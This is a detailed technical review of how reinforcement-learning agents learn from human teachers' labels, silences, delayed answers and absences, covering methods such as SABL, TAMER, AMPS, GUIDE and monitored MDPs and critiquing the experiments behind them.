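Simulated teachers gave a clearer picture because Loftin and colleagues could set the teachers' habits exactly. The agent moved around a grid of 225 squares and had to work out which of 192 policies the teacher had in mind. Each policy led to one of 48 goals, and some avoided one or both of two kinds of obstacle. The teachers misjudged 5 per cent of moves, and their silence rates were 0.1 or 0.9. The table shows how many steps the agent needed on average to identify the policy.

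| Teacher | I-SABL | SABL, ignoring silence | SABL, silence as disapproval | SABL, silence as approval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced | 44 | 47 | 67 | 66 |
| Reward-focused | 69 | 153 | 65 | Failed |
| Punishment-focused | 76 | 191 | Failed | 51 |

"Failed" means the agent didn't learn the policy in most runs. With the reward-focused teacher, learning took 2.4 times as long when the agent ignored silence as when it read silence correctly. With the punishment-focused teacher, it took 3.7 times as long. Reading silence backwards usually prevented learning. Wrong assumptions mattered less with the balanced teacher because there was little silence to misread. I-SABL came fairly close to the best version of SABL in each row without knowing the teacher's habits in advance.

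I-SABL also needed the fewest explicit labels from the punishment-focused teacher, about 15 compared with 54 from the reward-focused teacher. As the agent improved, it made fewer mistakes for her to punish, and it could treat her silence as confirmation.

These teachers never changed their habits, but people sometimes do. Loftin and colleagues compared the two halves of each session in their first study and found that the strategy stayed the same in 85 per cent of sessions. Of the 64 sessions that began reward-focused, 10 ended balanced, possibly because people wanted to correct the few remaining mistakes. One participant ignored mistakes throughout, but rewarded every correct move at first and later only some of them, at random, so silence was strong evidence of error early on and much weaker evidence later. I-SABL assumes fixed habits, so it would have averaged the two periods.

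### Silence about Pac-Man

Cederborg and colleagues found that agents learned best when they treated silence as approval. Their volunteers watched recordings of Pac-Man games that the experimenters had played, and pressed one key for "correct action" and another for "bad action". At first, nobody told the volunteers what silence would mean.

The researchers then split the 26 volunteers into two groups of 13. They told one group that Pac-Man would take silence to mean it had made no mistake, so they should press "correct" only when sure that a move was the best one. They told the other group that Pac-Man would take silence to mean it could have done better, so they should press "bad" only for serious mistakes. Both groups judged the same games again, mirrored left to right so they looked new. Every volunteer judged the same moves under each set of instructions, so differences in the labels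 couldn't come from differences in play.

Each set of labels then guided a learning agent through 1,000 games. The table shows average scores on the two test boards.

| Source of labels | Board 2 | Board 3 |
|---|---|---|
| No teacher | 426 | 354 |
| Simulated teacher | 444 | 372 |
| Volunteers, no instructions about silence | 462 | 413 |
| Volunteers told that silence means approval | 447 | 371 |
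| Volunteers told that silence means disapproval | 459 | 410 |

The volunteers' original labels beat the simulated teacher's on both boards. Cederborg and colleagues had expected the opposite, but the simulated teacher recognised only one winning strategy. The published confidence intervals are narrow, at most about 6 points either way for the volunteers. But they count 30 learning runs with one person's labels as 30 separate samples, so the results for another 26 people could differ by more than that.

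Telling people that silence meant approval made their labels about as useful as the simulated teacher's, while telling them it meant disapproval hardly changed the scores. Cederborg and colleagues suggest that people may already use silence as approval, and that instructions only disturb this habit. But the agent seems to have ignored silence in this comparison. If so, a simpler explanation is that people who were asked to keep quiet about decent moves expressed much of their approval through silence, which the agent couldn't use.

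The researchers next took the labels people had given without special instructions and tried interpreting silence in different ways. Counting silence as "correct" produced the best learning on both boards. It even worked better than counting silence as "bad" when the labels came from people who had been told that silence meant disapproval.

As a check, Cederborg and colleagues also marked every recorded move "good" in one test and "bad" in another. Agents did significantly better when every move was marked "good", even though these labels contained no human judgement. The experimenters won some of the recorded games, whereas a player who moves at random almost always dies. So an agent that counts silence as approval partly imitates a competent player, whatever the teacher meant by keeping quiet. With C set at 0.7, one silence raises the estimated chance that a recorded move is good from 50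 to 70 per cent, and the agent then ranks that move above those that nobody has judged. They acknowledge that this accounts for part of their result, and they call for tests in other settings.

### How good the move was to begin with

The two teams' results are compatible, because the meaning of silence also depends on how likely the move was to be right to begin with. Suppose 80 per cent of the recorded Pac-Man moves were good, and a volunteer was as likely to stay silent after a good move as after a bad one. Her silence would contain no information, but 80 per cent of the moves she passed over would be good. If she taught an untrained dog that picks one of four directions at random, and so is right only 25 per cent of the time, 75 per cent of the moves she passed over would be wrong.

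Even if silence is evidence of error, the agent's conclusion should depend on how likely the move was to be right beforehand. With the mostly praising teacher from the SABL example, silence lowers that probability from 80 to 47 per cent for the Pac-Man player, and from 25 to 7 per cent for the dog.

The tasks and the teachers also differed. A rat comes from one side of the screen, so the direction the dog should go is obvious, and a person who says nothing when it goes the wrong way has probably chosen not to punish it. Many of the dog's trainers had also learned to reward good behaviour and ignore the rest. In Pac-Man, many moves are acceptable without being clearly best, and a teacher may stay silent about them because they seem fine or because they are hard to judge. The I-SABL and Pac-Man results therefore don't establish whether people usually intend silence as disapproval or approval.

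### An empty chair

SABL has no way to represent a teacher who isn't there. It assumes that she sees every move and chooses whether to respond. If the mostly praising teacher leaves, correct and wrong moves both meet silence every time, so silence no longer contains any information. But SABL still treats each one as 0.82/0.18, or about 4.6 to 1, against the move. Ten empty steps on one action multiply the odds against it by

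(0.82 / 0.18)¹⁰ ≈ 3,850,000

Suppose she had praised the forward push from square 3 five times before she left, which made the odds 59,000 to 1 in its favour. After ten more pushes with no feedback, the odds would be about 65 to 1 against it.

An agent that always takes the move it considers most likely to be right would stop pushing sooner, because after eight pushes without feedback it prefers the pull. Silence about the pull then counts in favour of the push, so the agent starts switching between the two, and its odds stay close to even. It has lost everything she taught it about that square. If the same thing happens on square 1, about half of its moves there pull the cup off the table.

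A teacher who mostly blames causes a different problem when she leaves, because SABL counts her silence as approval. Her silence can save the most labels while she is present, but it can also leave her with the most to correct when she returns. Suppose the agent reaches an unfamiliar square and tries a pull. Nobody objects, so it pulls again next time, growing more certain with each repeat. After ten silent pulls, it gives odds of 3.85 million to 1 that pulling is right, and the returning teacher must say "wrong" seven times to reverse this. After 1,000 silent pulls, she would need to say it about 690 times.

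I-SABL limits the damage by revising its estimate of the teacher's habits. Suppose the mostly praising teacher has watched 100 correct moves and 100 wrong ones, and stayed silent after 10 of the correct moves and 90 of the wrong ones. She then leaves, and the agent makes 1,000 more moves, 95 per cent of them correct. If the agent counts these as her silences, its estimates of her silence rates become roughly 0.91 after correct moves and 0.93 after wrong ones. It now treats her as someone who rarely responds to anything, so silence has almost no effect on what it learns. But when she returns and resumes her old habits, the agent will disregard her silences even though they are informative again, and it will need hundreds of observed moves to correct the estimates.

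An agent that ignores silence doesn't have this problem, since it still treats a praised push as good however long the teacher is away. In the simulations, agents that ignored silence took up to 3.7 times as long to learn as agents that interpreted it correctly. But they still learned the task, while agents that misinterpreted silence usually didn't. Ignoring silence is therefore probably the better choice unless the agent can detect when nobody is watching.

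## Timeouts, late answers and the agent's pace

An agent that learns from silence must first decide that no answer is coming. It usually does this with a timeout. After acting, it waits for a set time, records "no feedback" if it has received nothing, and moves on. Kessler Faulkner, Short and Thomaz used this method in the cup-pushing robot they tested with human teachers in *Policy Shaping with Supervisory Attention Driven Exploration*. An agent that acts at a steady pace also has a timeout, even if its designer never chose one, because it starts its next move whether or not the teacher has finished judging the last.

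The designer has to decide how long the agent should wait for an answer and what it should do if none arrives in time. The longer the agent waits, the fewer answers arrive too late. Its fallback behavior determines what it is doing when a late answer arrives, and whether it breaks anything before then.

### One late answer, two mistakes

Suppose a teacher answers 90 per cent of the arm's moves, and 80 per cent of her answers arrive before the timeout. Out of 100 moves, 72 get an answer in time, 18 get one too late, and 10 get none. The agent records silence after 28 moves, but she judged 18 of them, or about 64 per cent.

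When late answers are recorded as silence, the agent can learn less from silence. The teacher in the SABL example, who mostly gives praise, was about 4.6 times as likely to stay silent after a wrong move as after a correct one. If a fifth of her answers miss the timeout, a recorded silence is only 2.5 times as likely after a wrong move. An agent that still uses 4.6 will abandon good moves too quickly.

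A late answer does more damage if the agent credits it to the next move. In the example, 18 of the 90 labels would be attached to the wrong move. Suppose the teacher never misjudges a move, and four moves in five are good, in random order. Then 16 per cent of the labels attached to bad moves are praise meant for the previous move, while only 4 per cent of the labels attached to good moves are misplaced blame. As the agent improves, the share of misplaced praise among the labels on its remaining bad moves rises.

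### How long to wait

The right length depends on how the teacher's delays vary. Knox and Stone (2009), in *Interactively Shaping Agents via Human Reinforcement*, illustrate human delays with a gamma distribution, a lopsided curve with a long tail of slow answers. Suppose the teacher's delays follow their curve, shifted to start at 0.2 seconds, the shortest reaction they consider possible. Her average delay is then 0.76 seconds. If she answers 90 per cent of moves, and the agent moves on as soon as she does, the timeout has these effects:

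| Timeout | Answers that arrive in time | Moves recorded as silent | Late answers among those | Average wait per move |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 s | 29% | 74% | 86% | 0.47 s |
| 1 s | 78% | 30% | 67% | 0.71 s |
| 1.5 s | 95% | 15% | 33% | 0.82 s |
| 2 s | 99% | 11% | 10% | 0.88 s |

When the teacher answers most moves, doubling the timeout from one second to two removes nearly all the late answers and adds only 0.17 seconds to the average move, because most answers end the wait early. With a teacher who answers only 30 per cent of moves, the same change raises the average wait from 0.90 to 1.63 seconds. With no teacher present, 1,000 moves would take 33 minutes of waiting instead of 17.

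Real delays also depend on how hard a move is to judge. In tests by Scherf and colleagues, people typically needed more than two seconds to judge an unfamiliar object, over twice as long as for a familiar one. A two-second timeout would therefore give the agent most of the answers about easy cases but discard many of those about hard ones.

### When the time runs out

The simplest response to a timeout is to continue with the next move. This keeps learning fast, but a late answer may arrive while the agent is doing something else. The simulated arms that Harnack and colleagues studied carried on unless the teacher reported a mistake, in which case they undid the last move and tried another. Their teacher answered at once, but if a report came late, such an arm would undo a later move and leave the mistake in place.

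Repeating the move gives the teacher another chance to judge it, and a late label does less harm if the next move is the same. But a second forward push starts from a different square, so to repeat the first one, the arm would have to bring the cup back, which it can't do if the cup has fallen. Repetition suits moves that are reversible and harmless.

If the agent holds still after a move, late answers can arrive before there is another move to confuse them with. A cup on a table stays put in the meantime, but the underpowered car will roll back down its hill. The agent also can't hold still forever, since the teacher may have left. The remaining option is to take a known safe action, such as a move the teacher has already praised in that state. This protects the cup, but the agent learns little from it, and early in training there may be no such move.

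An agent can move on without an answer and still use one that arrives late. If it stores the time of every move, it can record "no feedback" provisionally and change the entry when an answer arrives. It then needs a rule for deciding which move the answer was about.

### Spreading a label over recent moves

TAMER, which learns to predict the teacher's labels, has such a rule. Knox and Stone designed it for tasks in which the agent acts too fast for anyone to judge one move before the next begins. They describe the teacher's delay by a probability density f(x), where x is the number of seconds between a move and the label. Suppose a label arrives now. The latest move began t₁ seconds ago, the one before it t₂ seconds ago, and so on, with t₀ = 0. The credit of move i is the probability that the label was meant for it:

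cᵢ = ∫ f(x) dx, from x = tᵢ₋₁ to x = tᵢ

The credits add up to 1. In the version with one stored estimate R̂ᵢ for each state and action, a label h then changes every recent estimate in proportion to its credit:

R̂ᵢ ← R̂ᵢ + α cᵢ [ h − (c₁R̂₁ + c₂R̂₂ + …) ]

The car in its valley acted about every 150 milliseconds, and Knox and Stone assumed that the teacher's delay was equally likely to be anywhere between 0.2 and 0.6 seconds. If a label arrives just as a move ends, that move gets no credit, because nobody could have reacted so quickly. The move before it gets 25 per cent, and the two before that get 37.5 per cent each. With α = 0.5 and all estimates at zero, one "right" label raises the estimates for those three moves by 0.125, 0.1875 and 0.1875.

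*Towards Interactive Reinforcement Learning with Intrinsic Feedback* describes a variant that applies the weights to the labels instead. For each move, the agent multiplies each label that followed by its credit, adds up the results and learns to predict the total. Two quick presses of the "right" button then count as stronger praise for the same move, whereas the original method treats them as two pieces of evidence for the same prediction.

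TAMER doesn't update without a label, so it needs no timeout to decide that one isn't coming. It assumes that each label refers to a single move, which Knox and Stone admit will sometimes be wrong. For example, a teacher who says "right" to a whole swing of the car is praising a dozen moves.

With this credit rule, 19 people trained cars that collected more reward over 20 attempts than either of two agents learning without a teacher. But Knox and Stone didn't test the car without the rule, so we can't tell how much it helped. The car often has to accelerate in the same direction for many moves in a row, so assigning a label to a move a few steps away from the intended one may do little harm.

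### What the delays rest on

The evidence for the assumed delays is thin. Knox and Stone relied on laboratory experiments that William Hockley published in 1984, in which people searched for items on a screen or in memory. According to *A Need for Speed* (Peng, MacGlashan and colleagues, 2016), Hockley's mean response times ranged from 0.54 to 1.09 seconds. Most of that range is above the 0.6 seconds that Knox and Stone allowed for the car. *Actor-Critic Reinforcement Learning with Simultaneous Human Control and Feedback* (2017) measured a delay of about 0.66 seconds, also above that limit, while people trained a robot.

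Later systems use much longer delays. Zhang, Ji and colleagues (2024), in *GUIDE*, report that Deep TAMER, a neural-network version of TAMER, spread each label over moves from 0.2 to 4 seconds old. In their system, the teacher rates the agent continuously by hovering a mouse over a scale. They shift all the ratings back by a fixed time, 2 seconds for a bowling game and 1 second for two games set in mazes, which they chose by trying the tasks themselves.

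A wrong assumption about the teacher's reaction time can put most of the credit on the wrong move. Suppose the arm acts once a second and the teacher takes a second and a half to react, so her label arrives half a second into the next move. If the agent uses the car's window of 0.2 to 0.6 seconds, the next move gets 75 per cent of the credit and the move she was judging gets 25 per cent.

Arakawa, Kobayashi and colleagues (2018), in *DQN-TAMER*, used a simulation to test agents whose assumptions about feedback delay were wrong. The teacher's label arrived with no delay 30 per cent of the time, one step late 60 per cent of the time, and two steps late 10 per cent of the time. An agent that ignores the delay will then attach twice as many labels to the following move as to the intended one, and they report that feedback could make such agents worse. Their own agent wrongly assumed that the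 three delays were equally likely, but it still learned successfully. This was a mild test, because the agent applied each label to the last three moves, which always included the intended one.

An assumed range of delays that leaves out some of the real ones is probably more dangerous. Arzate Cruz and Igarashi describe an experiment in which a small change to the assumed timing greatly affected performance. They also note that some people need more time to decide than others, which is a problem for any setting shared by all teachers.

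None of these systems learns an individual teacher's delay. Zhang and colleagues had the means to measure something close to it. Their 50 participants took a reflex test before training, yet everyone's ratings got the same shift. Those with faster reflexes trained better agents in a game of hide-and-seek, and Zhang and colleagues suggest that their ratings matched the intended moves more closely. Quick people may simply have been better teachers, though, since participants who scored well on other mental tests also trained better agents. (The correlation printed for the combined scores is 7.522, which is impossible, because a correlation can't exceed 1.)

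After ten minutes of a teacher's ratings and ten more of ratings from a model trained to imitate them, agents in the maze games succeeded up to 30 percentage points more often than agents using the same algorithm without a teacher. But the experiment didn't include unshifted ratings for comparison, so the gain doesn't show whether the choice of delay helped. Constant rating also removes the need for a timeout, but a teacher who looks away with the mouse resting on "good" goes on praising every move.

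Another possibility is to ask people how late their feedback was. In *Improving Policy Learning from Delayed Interventions* (Zhu, Meger and Dudek, 2026), supervisors who take over the controls afterwards give a rough estimate of their delay on a four-level scale.

### An agent that slows down when unsure

Peng and colleagues changed the agent's pace instead of correcting for the teacher's delay. People trained a virtual dog to obey commands such as "move the blue chair to the purple room" by rewarding it, punishing it or doing nothing. The dog used SABL to work out which task the person had in mind. It moved slowly when it was unsure of its next step and quickly when it was confident.

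It measured doubt by entropy, H, which is zero when one action is certainly best and grows as the probabilities even out:

H = −Σ p(a) ln p(a)

Here p(a) is the probability that action a is the best one. The time between steps, in seconds, was

T = 0.5 + 1.5 / (1 + e^(−10(H − 0.5)))

When the dog is certain, it takes a step about every half second. When it is choosing between two actions, it waits 0.72 seconds if it gives one of them a probability of 90 per cent, 1.25 seconds at 80 per cent, and 1.81 seconds at even odds.

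In a pilot study, 60 online workers each trained two dogs at two of four fixed paces (0.5, 0.75, 1 and 2 seconds per step). Slower dogs took longer to learn but needed fewer steps, and they received more explicit feedback. In the main study, another 60 people each trained two dogs in three simulated homes. This study compared the adaptive dog with dogs that always took 0.5 or 2 seconds per step.

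The adaptive dog learned in significantly less time than the slow dog, with a similar number of steps. It needed significantly fewer steps than the fast dog and didn't take significantly longer. The share of tasks people taught successfully didn't differ significantly among the three dogs. People responded to a larger share of the adaptive dog's slow steps than of its fast ones, so it got more feedback when it was in doubt.

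Peng and colleagues' results suggest that the adaptive dog avoided the main drawback of each extreme pace. Their conclusion that it "dominates" the fixed-pace dogs is too broad, because the main study had no dog with a fixed pace in between, such as one second per step, which might have done as well. The fast dog also took a step every half second, which is less than the shortest of Hockley's mean response times, so many people probably hadn't reacted before it moved again.

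Of the 87 per cent of teachers who expressed a preference, 73 per cent chose the dog that moved at a constant pace over the one whose pace changed, mainly because they found it easier to predict or control. Teachers gave more feedback when they were told that the pace reflected the dog's confidence, but this didn't noticeably improve learning.

### The missing experiment

The pilot study comes closest to testing the timeout, because a dog that learns from silence gives people four times as long to answer at two seconds per step as at half a second. But the slower pace also gives people more time to think and fewer moves to judge per minute, and one participant said it was less stressful. The extra feedback could have come from any of these differences, and the study didn't count late answers.

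None of these studies varied the timeout alone. Kessler Faulkner and colleagues don't report how long their robot waited. The calculations above show how many false silences a given timeout would produce if the teacher's delays followed a certain distribution, but not how much those silences slow learning or whether people answer faster when they know time is short.

In a simple first test, researchers could have an agent wait a generous five seconds after each move and log when every answer came. They could then replay the log with shorter timeouts and count the answers each timeout would have missed. To find out what the agent would have learned, they would have to run it again with each timeout, because an agent that misses an answer may choose a different next move.

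## Learning when nobody is watching

When the teacher goes to lunch, she stops labelling moves and can no longer catch the cup. An agent that knows she has gone can ignore the missing labels. It can also stick to moves she has approved, wait until she returns to experiment and ask questions, or keep learning from an estimate of the feedback she would have given.

### New moves in company, old ones alone

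In 2018 Kessler Faulkner and colleagues proposed attention-modified policy shaping (AMPS), in which the agent explores differently depending on whether anyone is watching. It builds on policy shaping, which treats labels as evidence about which action is best. For every state, AMPS keeps a list of the actions the teacher has seen and a list of the actions with more "right" labels than "wrong" ones. It then chooses each move as follows:

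- If the teacher is watching, the agent picks from the actions she hasn't seen in this state half the time, and from the approved actions the other half.
- If nobody is watching, it picks only from the approved actions.
- If there is nothing to pick from, it follows ordinary policy shaping.

Suppose the teacher has praised the forward push from square 3 but has never seen a pull from there. While she watches, the agent pulls half the time until she has seen one pull. While she is away, it always pushes. Trying an unseen move in front of her gives her something new to judge, and repeating an approved move in her absence takes the cup to squares where there is more to learn.

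The simulated task was to push a cup across a tabletop of 6 by 8 squares to a goal on the edge. The agent earned 100 points for reaching the goal, lost 125 if the cup fell and lost 1 for any other move. The simulated teacher labelled 90 per cent of moves while attentive, and never made a mistake. The table shows the area under the reward curve, which is roughly the total reward over 100 attempts.

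| Attempts watched | Policy shaping | AMPS | AMPS's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 of 100 | 4,878 | 7,024 | 44% |
| Half | 5,441 | 6,854 | 26% |
| All | 6,446 | 6,832 | 6% |

When the teacher watched more, policy shaping earned much more reward, while AMPS earned slightly less, presumably because it uses watched attempts to experiment. Most of AMPS's lead therefore comes from behaving better when nobody is watching. Kessler Faulkner and colleagues also call AMPS safer, but they report total reward rather than the number of falls, and a shorter route also raises total reward.

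The test on a real robot arm was much smaller. Fourteen people took part, but robot or human errors left only ten usable sessions. Each person taught one version of the robot, watching it for ten attempts, sitting behind a curtain for five, watching four more and leaving it alone for the last. Over the 20 attempts, AMPS averaged a total of −127 and policy shaping −181, a difference that could easily be chance (p = 0.787). The researchers then continued each robot's learning in simulation up to attempt 150. AMPS was about 14 per cent ahead there, but the difference was still not significant (p = 0.085). Their conclusion that AMPS does "consistently" better is too strong for ten people. They also suggest that its steadier results could earn more trust, but it was steadier only in the simulated continuation. In the lab, its totals varied more than twice as much as policy shaping's.

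In both experiments, the researchers set the periods of attention in advance and gave them to the robot, so it didn't have to detect whether anyone was watching. A robot that had to do this itself would sometimes be wrong. If it fails to detect a teacher who is there, it repeats an approved move and wastes a chance to learn. Wrongly detecting her after she has left is worse, because the robot then tries unseen moves with nobody to catch the cup. It also crosses those moves off its list of unseen moves, so she may not get to judge them when she comes back.

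Even with perfect sensing, an agent that only repeats approved moves stops looking for better ones. If the teacher has approved a long way round the table, the agent won't try a shortcut while she is away. The restriction also protects the cup only on squares where she has approved an action, because on other squares the agent goes back to exploring, whether or not anyone is there. The table had 48 squares with five possible actions on each, or 240 combinations, and the participants gave 47 to 88 labels.

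A mistaken approval can do more damage under AMPS than in ordinary policy shaping. If the teacher accidentally approves a pull off the edge and has approved no other action on that square, an unwatched AMPS agent will choose that pull every time, however low its estimated value. It will drop every cup that reaches the square until the teacher returns and corrects the label. With the paper's settings, a single fall lowers the pull's estimated value to −12.5, after which an agent using ordinary policy shaping would almost never choose it again. The simulated teacher made no mistakes, so the experiment could not show this problem.

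### Who is likely to be there

An agent that can predict when somebody will be present can plan its questions. Stephanie Rosenthal and Manuela Veloso developed mobile robots that ask people in their surroundings for help, and that learn who is likely to be present and who is likely to be correct. Both matter. Suppose Ann is at her desk nine times in ten and answers correctly 70 per cent of the time, while Ben is at his desk three times in ten and answers correctly 95 per cent of the time. A visit to Ann brings a correct answer 63 per cent of the time, and a visit to Ben only about 29 per cent. But Ben's answers are much stronger evidence. If the robot weighs answers as policy shaping does, the average shift in the log-odds towards the truth is

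Ann: 0.9 × (0.7 − 0.3) × ln(0.7/0.3) ≈ 0.31

Ben: 0.3 × (0.95 − 0.05) × ln(0.95/0.05) ≈ 0.80

A visit to Ben is therefore worth 2.6 times as much as a visit to Ann, even though he is usually out. If visits are slow and the robot needs some answer today, Ann may still be the better choice.

The robot can learn how often each person is in by counting the visits they answer, but it can't learn from those counts how often their answers are right.

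An estimate of presence also tells the agent how much to read into silence. The mostly praising teacher from the SABL example stays silent after 82 per cent of wrong moves and 18 per cent of correct ones, so if she is certainly there, one silence counts 4.6 to 1 against the move. If there is an even chance that she has left, it counts only

(0.5 × 0.82 + 0.5) / (0.5 × 0.18 + 0.5) ≈ 1.5

But teachers don't come and go between one move and the next. If she is either there for ten moves in a row or away for all ten, ten silences about the same action count

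(0.5 × 0.82¹⁰ + 0.5) / (0.5 × 0.18¹⁰ + 0.5) ≈ 1.14

An agent that judged separately at each move whether the teacher was present would instead reach odds of about 76 to 1. A long silence is mainly evidence that she has gone. If the agent started with even odds about the move as well, it should now be 94 per cent sure that nobody is there.

Such estimates depend on people keeping their habits. Suppose Ann answered 90 of the robot's first 100 visits and then moved to another building. If the robot estimates her availability as (answers + 1) / (visits + 2), the estimate falls to one half only after 80 unanswered visits. If the robot counted only the last 20 visits, this would take about nine, but an estimate from so few visits also varies more by chance.

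Strangers in a public building are harder to predict. In *SAIL*, Short, Allevato and Thomaz put a robot arm in the atrium of a university-style public building with no attendant or instructions. The robot already knew one way to put a block in a bowl and one way to pour it out, and was looking for others. When somebody approached, it asked for help and showed a "success" and a "failure" button. When nobody was there, it kept practising and recorded its sensor readings without a label. Over six sessions of 45 minutes to an hour, passers-by labelled 163 of its 496 actions.

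In the first two sessions, most people left after seeing one or two steps, about a quarter of a full demonstration. Short and colleagues therefore had the robot choose a useful action and ask about it whenever anyone was present. They also noticed that people often kept answering until the robot failed, and then walked away. An availability model that assumes people come and go independently of the robot would not capture this pattern. A nearby observer, rather than the robot, recorded how many people were available.

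### Which questions to ask

A robot that can ask people only a few questions has to choose them well. In SAIL, the robot kept two records of its sensor readings for each step of a task, one from runs that people had called successes and one from runs they had called failures. It compared the readings for each new movement with both records and preferred to ask about movements that matched them about equally well. This method separated good movements from bad ones faster than asking about whichever movement the robot had tried least. The records also let the robot guess whether an unlabelled run had succeeded, so it could make use of runs it had practised alone.

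Another approach is to ask for help only when learning gets stuck. *Selective Progress-Aware Querying for Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning* (Muraleedharan and J H, 2025) presents a version called SPARQ. The agent tracks a measure of progress, such as its average score or its distance from the goal. It asks if progress has worsened by more than a set amount or has not improved for a set number of steps, provided it has questions left in its budget and has waited long enough since the last one. The teacher then chooses the next action.

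They tested this on a simulated arm that had to pick up a cube, with a program as the teacher.

| When the agent asks | Success rate | Share of budget used | Return after the cost of asking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 61% | 0% | 91.1 |
| Every step | 100% | 26.6% | 198.4 |
| At random | 100% | 12.6% | 196.6 |
| When progress stalls | 100% | 13.2% | 192.4 |

SPARQ matched constant asking with half as many questions, but so did asking at random. Muraleedharan and J H acknowledge that the task was so simple that questions at many different moments were equally helpful. An agent that asked at every step needed only 1.33 questions per success, so a typical attempt lasted one or two steps and offered few moments to choose between. Even constant asking used barely a quarter of the budget, so the limit had no effect.

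Another weakness of the rule is that an agent that has mastered a task has also stopped improving, so it keeps asking questions. Muraleedharan and J H suggest switching questions off once the success rate has stayed high for a while. Their simulated teacher also always answered. An agent that gets stuck when no teacher is available would need to keep its question until one arrives.

### Rewards that nobody sees

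A bad action can still do harm when no teacher is there to judge it. *Monitored Markov Decision Processes* (Parisi, Mohammedalamen and colleagues, 2024) builds this into the mathematical description of the task. The usual description, a Markov decision process, consists of states, actions, rewards and the probabilities of moving from one state to another. The paper adds a monitor, which determines whether the agent sees each reward. The monitor has its own states (the owner is home or away), its own actions (ask the owner, switch on a camera) and its own rewards, such as a small penalty for asking.

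Every move earns an environment reward rᴱ, but the agent may observe only the symbol ⊥, meaning "unobservable". Its goal is still to maximise the discounted sum of

rᴱ + rᴹ

where rᴹ is the monitor's reward. The sum includes the rewards the agent never sees. In their example, a household robot spills water while the owner is out. If the water dries before she comes home, nobody ever complains, but the spill was just as undesirable. The owner here reports a reward and does not create it, unlike the teacher in TAMER, whose labels are all the agent has.

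The simplest way to deal with a missing reward is to record it as zero. Suppose a robot arm can move a full cup of tea gently, which costs 1 point in lost time, or with a jerk, which saves the time but costs 10 points in spilled tea. A clock always shows the lost time, but only the teacher can see the spill, and she is there for one move in twenty. The average recorded reward for a jerk is then

0.05 × (−10) + 0.95 × 0 = −0.5

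which looks better than −1 for a gentle move. The agent learns to jerk, although each jerk really costs 10. This happens whenever the teacher sees fewer than one move in ten. If she never sees a jerk, it looks entirely free.

Skipping moves with missing rewards doesn't necessarily help. Suppose the agent keeps separate Q-values for when the teacher is there and when she is away. It never sees a spill while she is away, so its value for jerking at those times stays at the initial zero, and it learns to avoid jerking only when she is there.

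To fix this, Parisi and colleagues have the agent learn the rewards separately from the Q-values. The agent estimates the reward for each move in each state from the times it saw that reward, and uses the estimate in its updates whether or not anyone is watching. A single observed jerk sets the estimate at −10. The agent then counts a jerk as −10 even in an empty room, because the spill depends only on the arm and the tea.

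*Generalization in Monitored Markov Decision Processes (Mon-MDPs)* (Mohammedalamen and Bowling, 2026) sets out the conditions under which this method converges on the best policy. The numbers of states and actions must be manageable, the agent must keep exploring, and there must be some chance of seeing the reward for every move in every state. Any reward it sees must also be true. The general definition given by Parisi and colleagues allows for a monitor that makes mistakes, but the guarantee does not cover one. If the teacher mistakenly wants the cup on the coaster and reports rewards to match, the agent will carry the cup there when it is alone.

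An agent may have to act to see a reward, and standard exploration methods can fail to make it do so. A common method is optimism, which assigns high values to untried actions so that the agent tries them. *Beyond Optimism* (2024) describes an agent that can collect a small coin nearby or a large one further away, but sees what a coin is worth only if it has first pressed a button. Each step carries a penalty. With the button off, an optimistic agent assigns both coins the same high value, so it takes the nearer one to avoid further penalties. It never learns that the other coin is larger, because it expects pressing the button to add steps without any benefit.

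Some rewards stay hidden whatever the agent does. Kazemipour, Taylor and Bowling (2025), in *Model-Based Exploration in Monitored Markov Decision Processes*, have the agent assume the worst about these rewards. They illustrate this with a character who has gone left many times without seeing the result. The character stops going left because there might be a snake there. They show that this method converges to a policy with the best possible worst case even when some rewards are never observable. But the agent gives up any reward it could have earned by going left if there is no snake.

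In a large task, the agent also has to guess about new situations from similar ones it has seen. Mohammedalamen and Bowling replaced the table of rewards with a neural network and tested it on a simulated robot that waters eight plants in a room of 100 squares. Watering a dry plant earns 1 point and watering a wet one loses 1. By generalising from watched plants to unwatched ones, the robot came close to the best policy in some settings where the table-based method has no solution. Even with a neural network, recording missing rewards as zero or ignoring them could lead to poor policies.

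The network may generalise too far and predict, for example, that a robot rewarded for watering dry ferns will also be rewarded for watering a cactus. Mohammedalamen and Bowling therefore train several networks and improve the policy using the ones that predict the worst results for it. If five networks predict rewards of 1, 1, 0.5, −1 and −1 for watering the cactus, the average is 0.1 and the robot waters it. If only the two lowest predictions are used, the average is −1 and the robot leaves the cactus alone. This works only if the networks' predictions for the cactus differ. If all five wrongly predict 1, the robot still waters it.

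### A stand-in for the teacher

Other systems predict the teacher's opinion instead of the task's reward. GUIDE, in which people rate an agent continuously with a mouse, trains a neural network Ĥ(s, a) to do this while the person is still there. The network is trained on the states, actions and ratings f to minimise the difference between f and Ĥ(s, a). Zhang and colleagues set aside one run in five to check that it wasn't just memorising. When the person stops, the program adds the network's predictions to the environment reward, as it did with the person's ratings.

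In the 50-person study described earlier, the stand-in took over for the second ten minutes of training. In the maze games, these agents needed half as much training time as agents without a teacher to reach the same level. The advantage was slight in the bowling game.

These results don't show how much the stand-in contributed. Zhang and colleagues checked its predictions on new runs and found them sensible, but they didn't compare it with having the agent learn from the environment reward alone for the second ten minutes. A good start from human ratings might account for much of the later advantage.

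In *Pref-GUIDE*, Ji and Chen (2025) returned to the same 50 people's ratings and found a problem with training a network to copy them. People often rated nearly identical behaviour very differently at different times. Ji and Chen think people reward any attempt early on and expect more later, although tiredness and wandering attention could also explain this.

Such drift can reverse what the stand-in learns. Suppose the arm starts clumsy, and in the first minute the teacher rates nine backward pulls at 0.3 and one forward push at 0.8. By the tenth minute she has become stricter, and rates nine pushes at 0 and one pull at −0.5. She preferred pushing throughout, but the pulls average 0.22 and the pushes 0.08. A network that learns these averages will favour pulling.

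Pref-GUIDE compares each rating only with others from about the same time. It takes ten consecutive ratings, which cover five seconds, and turns them into 45 pairs. In each pair, it marks the behaviour with the higher rating as preferred, or records a tie if the ratings differ by less than 5 per cent of the scale. A reward model then learns from these preferences. In the example, it would learn to favour pushing.

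A second version has the 50 people's reward models vote on each pair. It records how many prefer each side and trains a new model on the result, so a close vote counts as a weak preference. Ji and Chen let the agents train for a further 15 minutes in the bowling game and 50 minutes in the two maze games after the human ratings ended. (They say that the bowling ratings lasted five minutes, although Zhang and colleagues give ten.)

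The single-person version beat GUIDE in all three games with ratings from the 15 people who did best on a set of mental tests. With ratings from all 50 people, it did slightly worse than GUIDE in the treasure-finding game. Voting worked best with either group, and in both maze games it also beat a detailed reward that experts wrote by hand.

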